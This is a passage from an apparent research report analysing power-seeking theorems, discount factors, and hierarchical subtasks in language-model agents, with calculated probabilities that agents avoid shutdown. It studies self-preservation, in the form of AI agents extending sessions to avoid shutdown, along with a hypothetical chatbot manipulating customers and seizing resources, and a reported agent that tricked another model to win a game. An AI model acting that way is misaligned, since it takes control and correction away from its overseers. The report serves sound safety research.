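In 2021, Alexander Turner, the first author of the power-seeking paper, argued about these issues online with a commenter called ofer. The argument began in the thread *TurnTrout comments on Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (TurnTrout is Turner's username). ofer claimed that if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, and every state offers the same number of actions, then all the states the agent can reach at a given time have equal POWER, assuming each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. The eight-text tree is an example. ofer thought a sufficiently detailed model of the real world would also have this structure, so POWER would not match what people mean by power.

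ofer's illustration was a student who writes about everything she does in a blog that nobody reads. If the modeller includes the blog in the state, the student can never reach the same state by two routes, and POWER no longer distinguishes between her choices. Turner replied that one can make POWER give strange answers by making "really weird modelling choices", and that the results hold under many reasonable ones. He also noted that a real agent would probably plan using learned concepts rather than raw states. ofer answered that the strangeness isn't needed. In a model that records the location of every atom, different sequences of actions would always give different states, because there is so much detail for them to change.

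Turner responded at more length in a short post, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, arguing that the modeller has no free choice of MDP for a given agent. The agent's designers decide what it receives as input and what it can output, and the environment determines what happens next. If the next input depends only on the current input and the action, these facts fix the MDP. In Pac-Man, someone might propose that being caught by the red ghost is an enormous number of different final states, in which case most goals would favour being caught. Turner says this is a false claim about how the agent encodes the game screen. The same reply works against anyone who invents extra shutdown states on paper, but not against Thorstad's Dreamland, because Thorstad imagines adding the harmless states to the agent's actual environment.

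In the comments on the post, ofer described a sales chatbot for which each episode is one exchange with a customer. ofer argued that POWER is the same for all states at a given time if the state is all the text so far and the chatbot can keep writing after the customer closes the browser window. Turner agreed, and added that no goals in this environment are useful for most other goals. ofer objected that a capable enough chatbot would still have reason to seek control, and might manipulate or hack the customer, take over resources, and prevent anyone from interfering with its plan.

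Turner answered that an optimal policy is already as capable as a policy can be, and that optimal policies have no such tendency in the pure text model. In that model, nothing in the world changes what the agent can write, so an agent with an arbitrary goal over texts has no more reason to write a string that hacks the customer than to write any other string. He thought ofer was switching between the text model and a model of the real world. Once the model includes the possibility that someone shuts the chatbot down for saying strange things, the tree is no longer regular and POWER is no longer equal.

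For the text model as stated, Turner seems clearly right, and the eight-text tree is a small version of his argument. But ofer's point still holds in a different form. ofer had in mind a particular goal, the amount of money the customer pays, and a model of an Earth-like world in which the agent's strings appear. If some string would lead to a takeover that brings in more money than anything else, an optimal agent with that goal writes it, or something at least as good. Turner called this vacuous, since the same is true of any string. He is right about what most goals favour, but that is less reassuring about a chatbot trained to make sales. ofer said the claim was not about most reward functions, and suggested weighting goals by how simple they are to describe.

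### The action logger

ofer then generalised the blog. Take any environment and add an action logger, a component that records every action the agent takes and affects nothing else. No two sequences of actions now lead to the same state, so if the number of available actions is constant, the states form a regular tree. ofer found it absurd that adding a harmless record could remove an agent's reasons to seek power.

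The construction itself is sound. Any environment in which several paths lead to one state becomes a tree if each state also stores the path taken. *Expected flow networks in stochastic environments and two-player zero-sum games* (2023) describes this conversion for flow networks and notes that it in effect multiplies the reward of each end state by the number of paths to it.

In one version of the shutdown choice, the agent first accepts or avoids shutdown and then presses one of three buttons. Each button leads to a different final state if the agent avoided shutdown, and does nothing if it accepted. As in the original example, there are three final states besides shutdown, and avoidance is optimal for 75% of random goals at γ = 1. If a logger records the button pressed in either case, shutdown splits into three final states that differ only in the log, and the share of random goals for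 which avoidance is optimal falls to 50%.

Turner accepted that the tendency disappears for goals about the world and the log together. He argued that agents with the original goals, which ignore the log, still favour avoiding shutdown just as often as before. In the example, an agent with such a goal gives all three logged versions of shutdown the same reward, so the figure stays at 75%. The population of goals has changed. Most of the new goals depend on the contents of the log, and it is easy to write a reward for any sequence of button presses.

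He also found the logger peculiar because, unlike a security camera, it keeps recording the agent's actions after the agent is gone. If the log stops at shutdown, accepting shutdown again leads to only one final state, and avoidance returns to 75% even for goals that include the log. ofer replied that one can imagine the agent shut in a box, unable to affect anything outside, while the logger still detects its choices. ofer also argued that if the environment's laws allow the past to be worked out from the present, the state implicitly contains the record and no separate device is needed.

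Turner and ofer agree that a large population of unstructured goals over very detailed states produces no tendency toward power-seeking, and that people tend to give AI systems goals with more structure. They disagree about how much the theorems show about such goals. Turner expected instrumental convergence to appear in practice, perhaps because simpler goals are likelier, but he didn't find it obvious that weighting by simplicity would produce it, since many simple goals also refer to past actions. ofer thought it would, because a goal that refers to many particular actions takes a long description. Neither offered a proof. The logger is therefore a fairly strong objection to treating a claim about "most reward functions" as a forecast, but a weak objection to the idea that agents with ordinary goals would avoid shutdown.

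### Choosing the architecture

Adam Shimi, who also took part in the discussion of Turner's post, agreed with its conclusion but not its reasoning. He accepted that the real world largely fixes the MDP once someone has chosen the agent's inputs and outputs, but he said that this choice is subjective. For example, a Pac-Man agent could have just three states: the start, being caught by the red ghost, and living happily ever after. Avoiding the ghost and being caught would then each lead to a single final state, so neither would be power-seeking.

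Shimi expected the options to be limited in practice, because designers want a model simple enough to use, which rules out the blog, and detailed enough to perform well, which rules out three-state Pac-Man. He guessed that the reasonable models in between mostly agree about power-seeking. Turner replied that he had never claimed there was one correct architecture. To predict what will happen, he said, one should consider the environment, the encodings designers might give the agent, and the goals they might assign under each, then apply the theorems to every case. He thought it plausible, but did not claim, that the encoding would make little difference in practice.

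Turner's position therefore protects the theorems from arbitrary redescription of an existing agent, but Shimi is right that it gives no single prediction about agents that nobody has built yet. The gap between 30% and 75% in the session example also suggests that Shimi's guess needs checking case by case, because a reasonable designer might use either encoding.

Language-model systems already encode states in different ways. Yang and colleagues describe systems that periodically replace the conversation history with a summary, and others that erase intermediate reasoning. Two different conversations with the same summary then put the agent in the same state, so the states no longer form a tree, even though the agent still writes one token at a time. The agent may also lose information that affects what happens next. The environment is then only partly observable, and the theorems do not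 strictly apply.

If an agent's state is the full transcript, its states form a tree even when each decision is a whole tool call, because the agent can reach each transcript in only one way. A comparison between a token model and a tool-call model of the same agent therefore has to use the same state encoding for both, or it will mix the effect of step size with the effect of the encoding.

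## Agents trained on tool calls and on tokens

Developers can train the same tool-using agent with either the token or the turn as its decision step, using the full transcript as the state in both cases. If the encoding is fixed, the agent can produce the same set of finished transcripts either way, so any difference in what is optimal must come from how the decision model spreads rewards and discounts over the steps.

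Training adjusts the probabilities of tokens whether the step is a turn or a token, because a language model outputs only tokens. The agent attempts a task many times, and the training software scores the attempts and makes the better ones more likely. If the step is a turn, each tool call gets one score, and the discount factor γ applies once per call. The probability of a call is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the software can make the call more likely by raising the probability of any of them. If the step is a token, each token gets its own score, and γ applies once per token.

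### Discounting inside a tool call

A single score for a call does not show which tokens were responsible for it. Wen, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition*, give the example of an agent in a simulated household that chooses among three commands differing only in the last token. If "walk to kitchen" is the right command, training should mainly raise the probability of "kitchen", but a score for the whole command doesn't ensure this. The number of possible calls also grows exponentially with their length. Earlier methods avoided this problem by giving the agent a short list of valid commands, which is impossible when the agent has to write a program.

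Alternatively, training can treat each token as an action and give every token a reward of zero except the last one in a call. To analyze the effect, Wen and colleagues split the discount γ into γ_w, which applies between two tokens of the same call, and γ_a, which applies between the end of one call and the start of the next. Ordinary token-level training uses the same value for both.

Take a call of n tokens that earns a reward R when it is complete, and work backwards. The last token is worth R plus γ_a times the value of the best first token of the next call. Each earlier token is worth γ_w times the token after it. If the next call has m tokens and is worth Q′ once complete, token j of the current call is worth

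γ_w^(n−j) × [R + γ_a × γ_w^(m−1) × Q′].

If the step is a whole turn, the call is worth R + γ_a × Q′. This equals the token model's value at every token when γ_w = 1. When γ_w is smaller, the token model gives lower values, and the gap grows with the length of the call.

With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, the reward for a 50-token call is discounted to 0.99^49, or about 61%, at the call's first token. The gap between the token model and the turn model widens with every later call. If the next call also has 50 tokens, its reward is discounted to about 37% at the first token of the current call, compared with 99% in the turn model. The token model discounts by 0.99^50, or about 0.605, from one call to the next, so an agent whose γ makes it look patient has a horizon of two or three calls.

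A lower value would be harmless if it were lower by the same factor for every choice, but it isn't. Suppose the agent can collect a reward of 1 with this call or 1.5 with the next one. At 0.99 per turn it waits, and at 0.99 per token it doesn't, because 1.5 × 0.605 is only about 0.91. Length matters as well. A 10-token call that earns 0.7 is worth about 0.64 at its first token, which beats a 50-token call that earns 1 and is worth 0.61. (These two comparisons are original to this report, as are the calculations for the office agent below.)

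Wen and colleagues describe the mismatch as an unrealistic assumption that later words in a sentence matter more than earlier ones. This fairly describes the weights within a call, but the preference for short calls and early rewards seems more important for predicting what an agent will choose.

### Two ways to make the models agree

In the same paper, Wen and colleagues fix this by setting γ_w to 1 and applying the ordinary γ only at the last token of each call. They prove that the best sequence of tokens then spells out the best call. The learner still gets a separate signal for each token, and it chooses from the vocabulary n times instead of choosing once among all possible strings of n tokens.

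Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, use a different construction in a proof. They start from a model in which each decision is a whole utterance, their word for what the agent writes in one turn, with a discount of γ per utterance and no fixed end. They then build a token model and call it equivalent, in the sense that any policy that writes token by token has the same value in both models at the start of every turn. The construction has these conditions:

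- Every utterance has the same length, L tokens. A special padding token fills up the shorter ones.
- The discount per token is γ^(1/L), so L tokens discount as much as one utterance did.
- The environment gives its reward only at the end of an utterance.
- The state includes the part of the utterance that the agent has already written.

The values in the two models are proportional rather than equal. The first reward arrives L − 1 tokens after the first token, so the token model multiplies it by γ^((L−1)/L), while the utterance model gives it full weight. Every later reward is smaller in the token model by the same factor, which is about 0.95 for γ = 0.95 and L = 64. This arithmetic is also this report's own. Because the factor is constant, the same policies are optimal in both models.

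This is the conversion of γ from the earlier discussion of shorter steps, and it depends on the padding. A real agent stops writing when its call is complete. Without padding, a 10-token call at γ^(1/64) per token would discount later rewards by less than 1%, while a 64-token call would discount them by 5%. The agent would again prefer short calls, though much less strongly than at 0.95 per token. Wen and colleagues' approach needs no padding, because tokens inside a call add no discounting, however many there are.

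For calls of 50 tokens each, the schemes compare as follows.

| Discounting scheme | Share of a call's reward seen by its first token | Discount from one call to the next |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 at every token | 0.611 | 0.605 |
| 1 inside a call, 0.99 between calls | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.99^(1/50) at every token | 0.990 | 0.99 |
| 1 throughout | 1 | 1 |

### How much the mismatch matters in training

Wen and colleagues compared their method with token-level training that used a single γ. Two of the three environments, a cooking game and a simulated household, offer about ten commands at a time, each 5 to 10 tokens long. In the third, the agent writes data-analysis code of up to 128 tokens per attempt and revises the code when it fails. The agents were 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Code Llama models.

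The paper keeps γ_a at 0.95 in its main experiments. At 0.95 per token, the first token of a ten-token command receives 63% of the reward, and the first token of a 128-token program receives about 0.15%. Ordinary token-level training should therefore do somewhat worse on the commands and much worse on the code. This is roughly what happened, with a consistently larger gap on the coding tasks. In the household environment, lowering γ_w from 0.95 to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 also progressively widened the gap.

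With short commands, the mismatch did not always hurt performance. When the household agents faced new tasks, such as heating a pizza instead of a pancake, ordinary token-level training beat a method that scores whole commands on four of the six listed tasks. The corrected method did best of the three on five of the six.

The paper also reports that γ_a = 1 did much worse than 0.95, and concludes that γ has to be below 1 between turns. The result probably depends partly on how the paper measures success. The household environment gives a single reward of 1 for finishing, and in the paper's tests on new tasks, the reported return is higher when the agent takes fewer steps. An agent with γ = 1 has no reason to finish early, so it would score worse on this measure even if it always finished.

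Learning can differ greatly between two models that have the same optimal policies. Zhou and colleagues train a critic, a network that estimates total future reward, on whole turns and use its estimates to train the token choices inside each turn. They prove an upper bound on the critic's error. The corresponding bound for a token-level critic is γ√L times as large, or 7.6 times with a discount factor γ of 0.95 and L = 64 tokens per turn. These are worst-case bounds, so actual errors could differ by much less.

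Their experiments support the same conclusion. In a game of Twenty Questions, the new method needed fewer than 1,000 samples to reach a score that Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm, took more than 100,000 to reach when each token was a step. PPO discards its data after each update and the new method reuses it, so step size explains only part of the difference. A token-level version of deep Q-learning, which also reuses data, never scored above zero, though the paper mentions this only in passing.

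Zhou and colleagues list a discount of 0.95 for both their turn-level critic and token-level PPO on this game, but the list does not specify whether PPO's discount applies per token or per turn. If it applies per token, PPO's horizon is about 20 tokens, or a few short questions in a game that allows twenty. Comparing the two agents' willingness to plan ahead requires knowing which unit was used.

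### What developers set γ to

Most developers avoid the problem by keeping the default of γ = 1. Yang and colleagues describe this default in their June 2026 survey and suggest a smaller γ as a simple way to shorten responses, but say that researchers have largely not explored the idea.

The default developed largely in settings where a model gives a single answer to a single question. For agents that take many turns, *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three choices of action: a token, a response, or the whole interaction. Treating the whole interaction as one action fixes γ at 1, because there is only one decision. Many researchers do this when they train multi-turn agents with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. Liu and colleagues object that this approach removes the incentive to solve problems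 quickly.

Their own experiment trains a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50. After each guess, the agent learns whether the number is higher or lower. Each response is one action, and they repeat the training with different values of γ. Agents with a lower γ took fewer turns and moved towards binary search, in which each guess halves the remaining range. The paper gives the optimum as log2(50), or about 5.6 turns, but a perfect binary search averages about 4.9 guesses and never needs more than six. The experiment covers only one small model and one game, but it shows that a discount per turn can change what a language model learns to do, in the direction the theory predicts.

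The paper also notes that earlier researchers using GRPO got efficient behaviour by tuning the maximum number of turns. An agent that runs out of turns loses the whole reward, so a turn limit can have some of the effect of a discount even when γ is 1.

Some methods use separate discounts within and between turns. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, train language models on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several slot-machine arms with unknown average payouts. The agent writes out its reasoning before each of 50 choices. PPO scores each token, with one discount between tokens and another for the step to the next choice. Only the last token of a turn receives the payout. The structure is the same as in Wen and colleagues, except that the developer can choose the discount within a turn.

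Chen and colleagues also use two values of λ, which sets how much training relies on later results rather than on the critic's estimates. Like γ, λ reduces the weight of distant results. But if the critic's estimates are accurate, λ does not change which policy is best, so a small λ is not evidence that the agent is short-sighted.

Others discount only between turns. Ding, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, train a 7-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems by writing and running code over at most three turns. All tokens in a turn share a score based on the rewards of that turn and later ones, discounted once per turn. The model averaged 51.26% on five sets of maths problems, compared with 49.78% for GRPO with the whole attempt as one action. The method also gives wrong attempts partial credit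 when their code resembles that of correct ones, so the gain isn't due to the discount alone. Ding, Le and colleagues nevertheless say that choosing the right discount factor, γ, is crucial.

Zhou and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.9 to 0.98 per turn, depending on the task. The default of γ = 1 therefore doesn't reliably indicate the value used to train agents over several turns.

### The office agent under each discount

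The office agent must decide whether to extend its session before noon. As before, it can reach three alternatives if it avoids shutdown, rewards are uniform and random, and the probability that avoidance is optimal is γ^Δ × 3/4. Suppose extending the session takes one extra call of 30 tokens. With another interface, it might take ten calls of three tokens each, for example to open a settings page, find the session and confirm. Or the agent might write 400 tokens of reasoning before its 30-token call.

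| Discount | One 30-token call | Ten 3-token calls | 400 tokens of reasoning, then the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 per token | 0.555 | 0.555 | 0.010 |
| 0.99 per turn | 0.7425 | 0.678 | 0.7425 |
| γ = 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Discounting per token penalises long outputs. Avoidance is almost never optimal for the agent in the last column, simply because it reasons before acting. Discounting per turn is unaffected by the length of the reasoning but penalises detours, and so penalises the awkward interface. With γ = 1, neither discount has any effect.

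Language models are usually trained with γ = 1, the setting closest to the condition of Corollary 6.14, Turner and colleagues' result that covers shutdown. The conditions aren't quite the same, because the corollary compares long-run averages over infinite time, while training episodes end.

If the only reward comes at the end and depends on the outcome the agent has reached, the difference hardly matters. The agent ranks outcomes exactly as the corollary does, provided it can reach them before the turn limit. It matters more if rewards arrive every turn. Suppose the final states pay their reward at each turn until the episode ends, and N turns remain from the moment shutdown would take effect. Shutdown pays for N turns, and the alternatives pay for N − Δ. The probability that avoidance is optimal is then

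(1 − Δ/N) × k/(k + 1).

For three alternatives, a delay of one turn and N = 100, this gives 0.7425, the same as an endless episode with γ = 0.99. With only three turns left, it gives 0.5. A short episode can therefore weaken the tendency to avoid shutdown as much as heavy discounting does, even when γ = 1.

Actual rewards can matter more than either. In Twenty Questions, Zhou and colleagues give the agent a reward of −1 for each question until it guesses the word, and 0 for a correct guess. If someone shut the agent down before its first question and the episode ended with no further reward, its total would be 0, the highest possible, so accepting shutdown would be optimal at any γ. If shutdown instead counted as a failure and gave a reward of −20, the agent would have a strong reason to avoid it. Both cases are consistent with the theorems, which are about most reward functions, but developers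 train on particular ones. Many add a small penalty per step to encourage speed, and what an agent learns about being interrupted may depend on whether an interruption stops the penalties.

### From optimal policies to trained agents

All of these probabilities describe an agent that knows its rewards and chooses optimally, but a trained model may do neither. In *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár assume instead that the agent learns a goal from the training-compatible goal set, which contains all the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that if the agent then faces a new situation in which it can either shut down or avoid shutdown, it is likely to avoid shutdown.

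The definition is based on the idea that many goals fit the training rewards equally well but differ in situations that training never reached, so one can again ask what most of them favour. This improves on counting all reward functions because it takes account of what developers rewarded. But it assumes that the trained agent has a goal in the relevant sense and pursues it competently in a new setting. It also requires assigning a probability to each compatible goal, which brings back Thorstad's objection to giving all permutations equal weight.

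The discount factor γ is a number in the training software, and the finished model never receives it. Training at 0.9 per turn may produce an agent that behaves as though it discounts by 0.9 per turn, but other goals could produce the same behaviour in training. For example, an agent that has learned to guess numbers quickly might discount later rewards. It might instead not discount at all but mildly dislike taking turns, equivalent to a penalty of 0.1 per turn. Or it might just have learned to do binary search, with no general attitude to delay.

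In the shutdown example, the discounting agent would find avoidance optimal 67.5% of the time with a one-turn delay and 44% with a five-turn delay. For the agent that dislikes turns, the figures are 65% and about 27%. Both calculations assume that each outcome gives its reward once, when the agent reaches it. The two agents are very similar over short delays but clearly differ over long ones. No such figures can be calculated for the agent that has only learned binary search. So even if a paper reports its γ and its decision step, some uncertainty remains about how its agent would weigh a delay outside training.

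Some evidence suggests that trained agents fall short of optimal long-run behaviour. Chen and colleagues found that training improved average results on bandit problems, often by making the agents greedier. The trained agents were more likely than the original models to stop exploring too early and fail badly as a result. This only weakly suggests that such agents would also be less careful than an optimal agent to keep outcomes reachable, because a bandit has no irreversible actions, so an agent that neglects a good arm can always go back to it.

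None of these training papers measures power-seeking. The closest thing to misbehaviour is in a paper by Zhou and colleagues, where an agent had to guess a city by questioning another language model. The agent learned to trick that model into revealing the name, and the researchers blocked such answers. The trick exploited a flaw in the environment and earned the agent only the reward for the current game.

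A direct test seems feasible. Researchers could train copies of one model on the same tasks with a discount factor of 0.99 per token, 0.99 per turn, or 1 (no discounting), then tell each copy that its session will end unless it extends it. They would need to repeat this with many reward functions, since the theorems make no prediction about any single one. They would also have to vary the command's length and the number of calls separately, because a test with only a 30-token command could not show whether an agent was avoiding long outputs or extra turns.

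## A gridworld in which the agent chooses subtasks

An agent that decides which subtask to work on next may commit itself to dozens of turns at once. The standard model of such decisions comes from *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999). An option, the paper's term for a subtask, consists of a set of states where it can start, a policy that picks actions while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. For example, an option for opening a door can start wherever there is a door, has a policy of reaching for the knob and turning it, and ends when the door is open. A basic action is also an option, one that always lasts one step.

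The main example is a grid of four rooms connected by hallways. At each step the agent tries to move one cell up, down, left or right. The move succeeds two thirds of the time, and otherwise the agent slips in one of the other three directions. Each room has two hallway options, one for each exit. A hallway option can start anywhere in the room, follows the shortest path to its exit, and ends once the agent leaves the room.

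To plan with an option, the agent needs to know where it will end and how long it will take. Sutton and colleagues combine the two into one number for each possible end state. They multiply the probability that the option ends there after exactly k steps by γ^k, then add up the results for every k. For example, if γ is 0.9 and an option reaches the hallway after three steps half of the time and after five steps the other half, the number is 0.5 × 0.729 + 0.5 × 0.590, or about 0.66. The option is worth the discounted reward collected on the way plus 0.66 times the value of being in the hallway. Choosing the option is a single decision, but the agent discounts future reward as if it had chosen every move separately.

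An MDP in which actions can take varying amounts of time is a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP). It is defined by a set of states, a set of actions, an expected reward for each action in each state, and a joint probability for the next state and the time taken. Sutton and colleagues prove that an MDP with any fixed set of options is an SMDP, provided the agent follows each option until it ends. This is because, once an option starts, its internal policy and ending condition determine how it behaves, so its reward, duration and end state depend only on the option and the state where it began. An option's behavior may also depend on what has happened since it started, for example so that it stops after a time limit.

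### What the hallway options do for planning

Sutton and colleagues plan by value iteration. The planner first sets every cell's value to zero except the goal's, and in each round it recalculates each cell's value from the values of the cells the agent could reach with one choice. With single moves, accurate values spread from the goal by one cell per round, so most of the grid still has a value of zero after two rounds. With hallway options and a goal in a hallway, the rooms next to the goal have accurate values after one round, and the whole grid does after two.

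When the goal is in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone can't fully solve the task, because they only take the agent to hallways. With both the options and the single moves, accurate values spread by only one cell in each of the first two rounds, which is enough to reach a hallway. From the third round on, they spread mostly room by room, and by the fourth they are nearly right everywhere. However, Sutton and colleagues cite a finding by Hauskrecht and others that extra options can slow value iteration if the initial value estimates are too high.

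The speed-up doesn't affect the power-seeking theorems, which assume that the agent has already found an optimal policy, but it could matter for an agent that plans for only a few rounds. Suppose the office agent's planner runs ten rounds with all values starting at zero, each step is a token, and extending the session takes thirty tokens. Ten rounds are too few to reach the rewards of the alternatives to shutdown, so the planner values those alternatives at zero and accepts shutdown for every goal that gives shutdown any reward. If "extend the session" is an option, one round covers all thirty tokens and the planner can take those rewards into account. Subtasks can therefore make a limited planner behave more like the optimal agent in the theorems.

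### Three menus for the shutdown choice

In the shutdown example, the agent can reach three alternatives Δ steps later than shutdown, and avoiding shutdown is optimal with probability 0.75 × γ^Δ. The environment stays the same in what follows. Only the menu changes, meaning the list of subtasks from which the agent may choose. (Sutton and colleagues don't discuss shutdown, so these calculations are original to this report.)

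Suppose first that the designer keeps all the basic actions and adds some subtasks, such as one that avoids shutdown and goes straight to a particular alternative. The optimal values stay the same, as Sutton and colleagues note. A subtask consists of basic actions, so the agent could already do everything the subtask does, and it can ignore any subtask that doesn't suit its goal. The optimal values are unchanged for every reward function, so the probability stays at 0.75 × γ^Δ and every state keeps the same POWER.

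However, the length of a decision can change whether it counts as power-seeking. A natural way to extend Turner and colleagues' definition to options is to compare the POWER of the states where decisions end, and a longer decision can pass through a state with more POWER without ending there. With Δ = 1, the basic action of avoiding shutdown leads to a state with POWER 3/4, compared with 1/2 for shutdown. The option that goes straight to an alternative ends in a final state, which also has POWER 1/2. An agent that takes this option visits the same states at the same times as one that takes the basic actions, but its one decision gains no more POWER than accepting shutdown would.

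Options can also make the gain from a decision larger. Turner and colleagues' bound says that one reversible step changes POWER by at most (c − b)(1 − γ), where all rewards lie between b and c. The same argument, applied to an option that always takes n steps to get from one state to another, limits the gain to

(c − b)(1 − γ^n).

In the corridor that takes 50 steps to walk, with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, a single step can gain at most 0.01. An option that walks the whole way can gain at most about 0.39, and it actually gains about 0.30. Gradual accumulation that is hard to notice in a log of single steps could therefore be obvious in a log of subtasks.

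If the designer removes the basic actions, the agent might be offered only two subtasks: accept shutdown, or avoid it and go to one particular alternative. The other two alternatives still exist, but the agent cannot choose them. The number of alternatives it can choose, k, falls from 3 to 1, so the probability that avoiding shutdown is optimal falls from 0.75 × γ^Δ to 0.5 × γ^Δ. With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 1, it falls from 0.7425 to 0.495, which makes shutdown optimal for a slight majority of goals. Avoiding shutdown also no longer leads to more POWER, if POWER counts only what the agent can reach through these subtasks.

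The figure of 0.5 assumes that the designer chose the alternative without regard to the agent's goal. A designer would more likely write a menu that suits the goal. If the menu offers whichever of the three alternatives is best for the goal, the agent loses nothing by the restriction and the probability returns to 0.75 × γ^Δ. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, first requires a good abstraction to still be able to represent near-optimal behaviour. A menu that met this requirement for a wide range of goals would have to keep nearly all the alternatives available, so it would hardly reduce the tendency to avoid shutdown.

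Finally, suppose the menu contains three subtasks, one for each alternative, and all of them begin by avoiding shutdown. In the office example, "enter the claims" might include extending the session whenever a closing notice appears. The agent then avoids shutdown for every reward function, even one that rewards only shutdown. But no top-level decision seeks power, since all three subtasks end in states with the same POWER. The theorems don't predict this agent's top-level choices because they compare available actions, and the menu doesn't include accepting shutdown.

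| What the agent can choose | Probability of avoiding shutdown | With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic actions, with or without added subtasks | 0.75 × γ^Δ | 0.7425 |
| Shutdown or one alternative, chosen without regard to the goal | 0.5 × γ^Δ | 0.495 |
| Shutdown or the alternative that best suits the goal | 0.75 × γ^Δ | 0.7425 |
| Only subtasks that include avoiding shutdown | 1 | 1 |

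In the last row, the subtasks already determine how shutdown is handled, so a record of which ones the agent chose contains no information about its attitude to shutdown. If training produced the subtasks, one can apply the theorems to that training to ask whether most goals would have led to subtasks that extend the session. If a programmer wrote them, the theorems don't apply, and one has to read the code.

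### Stopping a subtask early

So far the agent has always finished each option it started. Sutton and colleagues also consider an agent that, at every step, compares the value of continuing its current option with the value of choosing again, and stops if choosing again is worth more. By their interruption theorem, this agent does at least as well from every state as one that always finishes, and strictly better from any state where it has some chance of interrupting an option. The agent needs no new planning, because it uses the values it has already calculated on the assumption that every option runs to its end.

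In one example, an agent must cross an open area as fast as possible. It can only walk straight toward one of seven landmarks at a time, one of which is the goal. Walking all the way to each landmark before heading for the next takes 600 steps. If the agent may switch to the next landmark as soon as that is better, it cuts the corners and takes 474 steps. The best possible route takes 425.

Suppose a shutdown notice arrives in the middle of a subtask. Applying the theorem to this case is also original to this report. If the subtask ignores such notices and the agent always finishes its subtasks, the agent can respond only if the subtask ends before the session closes. For example, if subtasks take eight hours, the notice arrives at a random moment during one of them, and the session closes two hours after the notice, the agent has a 25% chance of getting to decide in time. With γ = 0.99 and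 Δ = 1, it avoids shutdown with probability 0.25 × 0.7425, or about 0.19. If subtasks take an hour, it always gets to decide in time, and the probability is 0.7425.

An agent that can interrupt its subtasks can respond to the shutdown notice however long those subtasks are. When the notice arrives, continuing the current subtask leads to shutdown and abandoning it gives the agent a chance to extend the session, so the agent abandons it exactly when avoiding shutdown is optimal. The probability is back to 0.7425. Long subtasks therefore don't protect against power-seeking if the agent can abandon them.

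Interruption can also make an agent accept shutdown. If the current subtask would extend the session automatically, an agent that always finishes its subtasks will avoid shutdown whatever its goal. An agent that can interrupt itself will stop the subtask and accept shutdown for the roughly one quarter of goals that favour it, provided that its menu includes accepting. In both cases, the agent that can interrupt itself behaves as it would if it chose every basic action.

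The theorem requires the agent to have correct values for its current state, and that state must include the shutdown notice. An agent that never saw a notice in training may poorly estimate the value of continuing after one, and then the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem also concerns only reward. If people ask an agent to stop and leave it to comply, it interrupts its subtask only if it values stopping more than continuing. Designers who want it to stop regardless have to put the request into every subtask's ending condition. Sutton and colleagues do something similar for the end of an episode, which automatically ends any running option, but a warning that the end is coming does not end the option.

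### Subtasks in language agents

In language agents, the options are often prompts. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of research on agents that use subtasks, describes a language model with a written goal in its prompt as an option. The option can start in any state, its internal policy is the model's output, and it ends when the model produces its end token, so the model itself decides when a subtask is over. The overview calls this the most widespread way of defining skills in agents built on language models. Options can also be much smaller. *Learning Temporal Abstractions via Variational Homomorphisms in Option-Induced Abstract MDPs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's unwritten intermediate thoughts as options.

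In *HiPER*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a language agent in a way that closely follows the options framework. At every turn, the agent decides whether to keep its current subgoal or write a new one in plain words, and then chooses an action. A subgoal can be any short text, not just an item from a fixed menu. The training method scores a subgoal by adding up the discounted rewards from the turns it lasted and multiplying the value of what follows by γ once for each of those turns, as in an SMDP.

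The decision to keep or switch subgoals has its own score, based on the estimated value of choosing a new subgoal minus the estimated value of continuing with the old one. The interruption theorem uses nearly the same comparison as a rule for when to stop, but Peng and colleagues use it to make switching more or less likely during training. A trained agent might therefore rely on what it learned about when switching is usually better, without comparing the two values in a new situation.

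With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method solved 97.4% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and 83.3% in WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The best earlier method solved 90.8% and 75.2%. Peng and colleagues report that the agent switches subgoals often early in training and then learns to keep one for several turns.

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model with the same method and got a different result. At the end of training, the model was still replacing a subgoal after a single turn on 55% of turns in ALFWorld and 60% in WebShop. They point out that if every subgoal lasts one turn, the agent acts like one without subgoals. The smaller model may explain part of the disagreement. The settings may too, because Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues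 switched off two of the original method's penalties on keeping a subgoal.

Their remedy is a small penalty during training for replacing a subgoal after one turn or keeping it for more than about eight. Subgoals then lasted 4.0 turns on average in ALFWorld and 2.9 in WebShop. The best success rates rose from 83% to 91% in ALFWorld and from 61% to 69% in WebShop. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the confidence interval for the gain in ALFWorld is 0.2 to 16 points. Quadrupling the penalty made subgoals even more stable but cut the gain in ALFWorld by about half.

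Any prediction that depends on the size of the decision step requires measuring how long subgoals last, because two agents with the same design can make a real choice of subgoal every turn or every four turns, depending on how training went. The penalty also discourages quick changes of subgoal whatever the reason, which could include a shutdown notice. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues warn that such penalties can suppress legitimate replanning and don't replace safety constraints on the task. Household chores and online shopping don't involve shutdown notices, so neither paper's results directly show how agents respond to them.

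### What each subtask is trying to do

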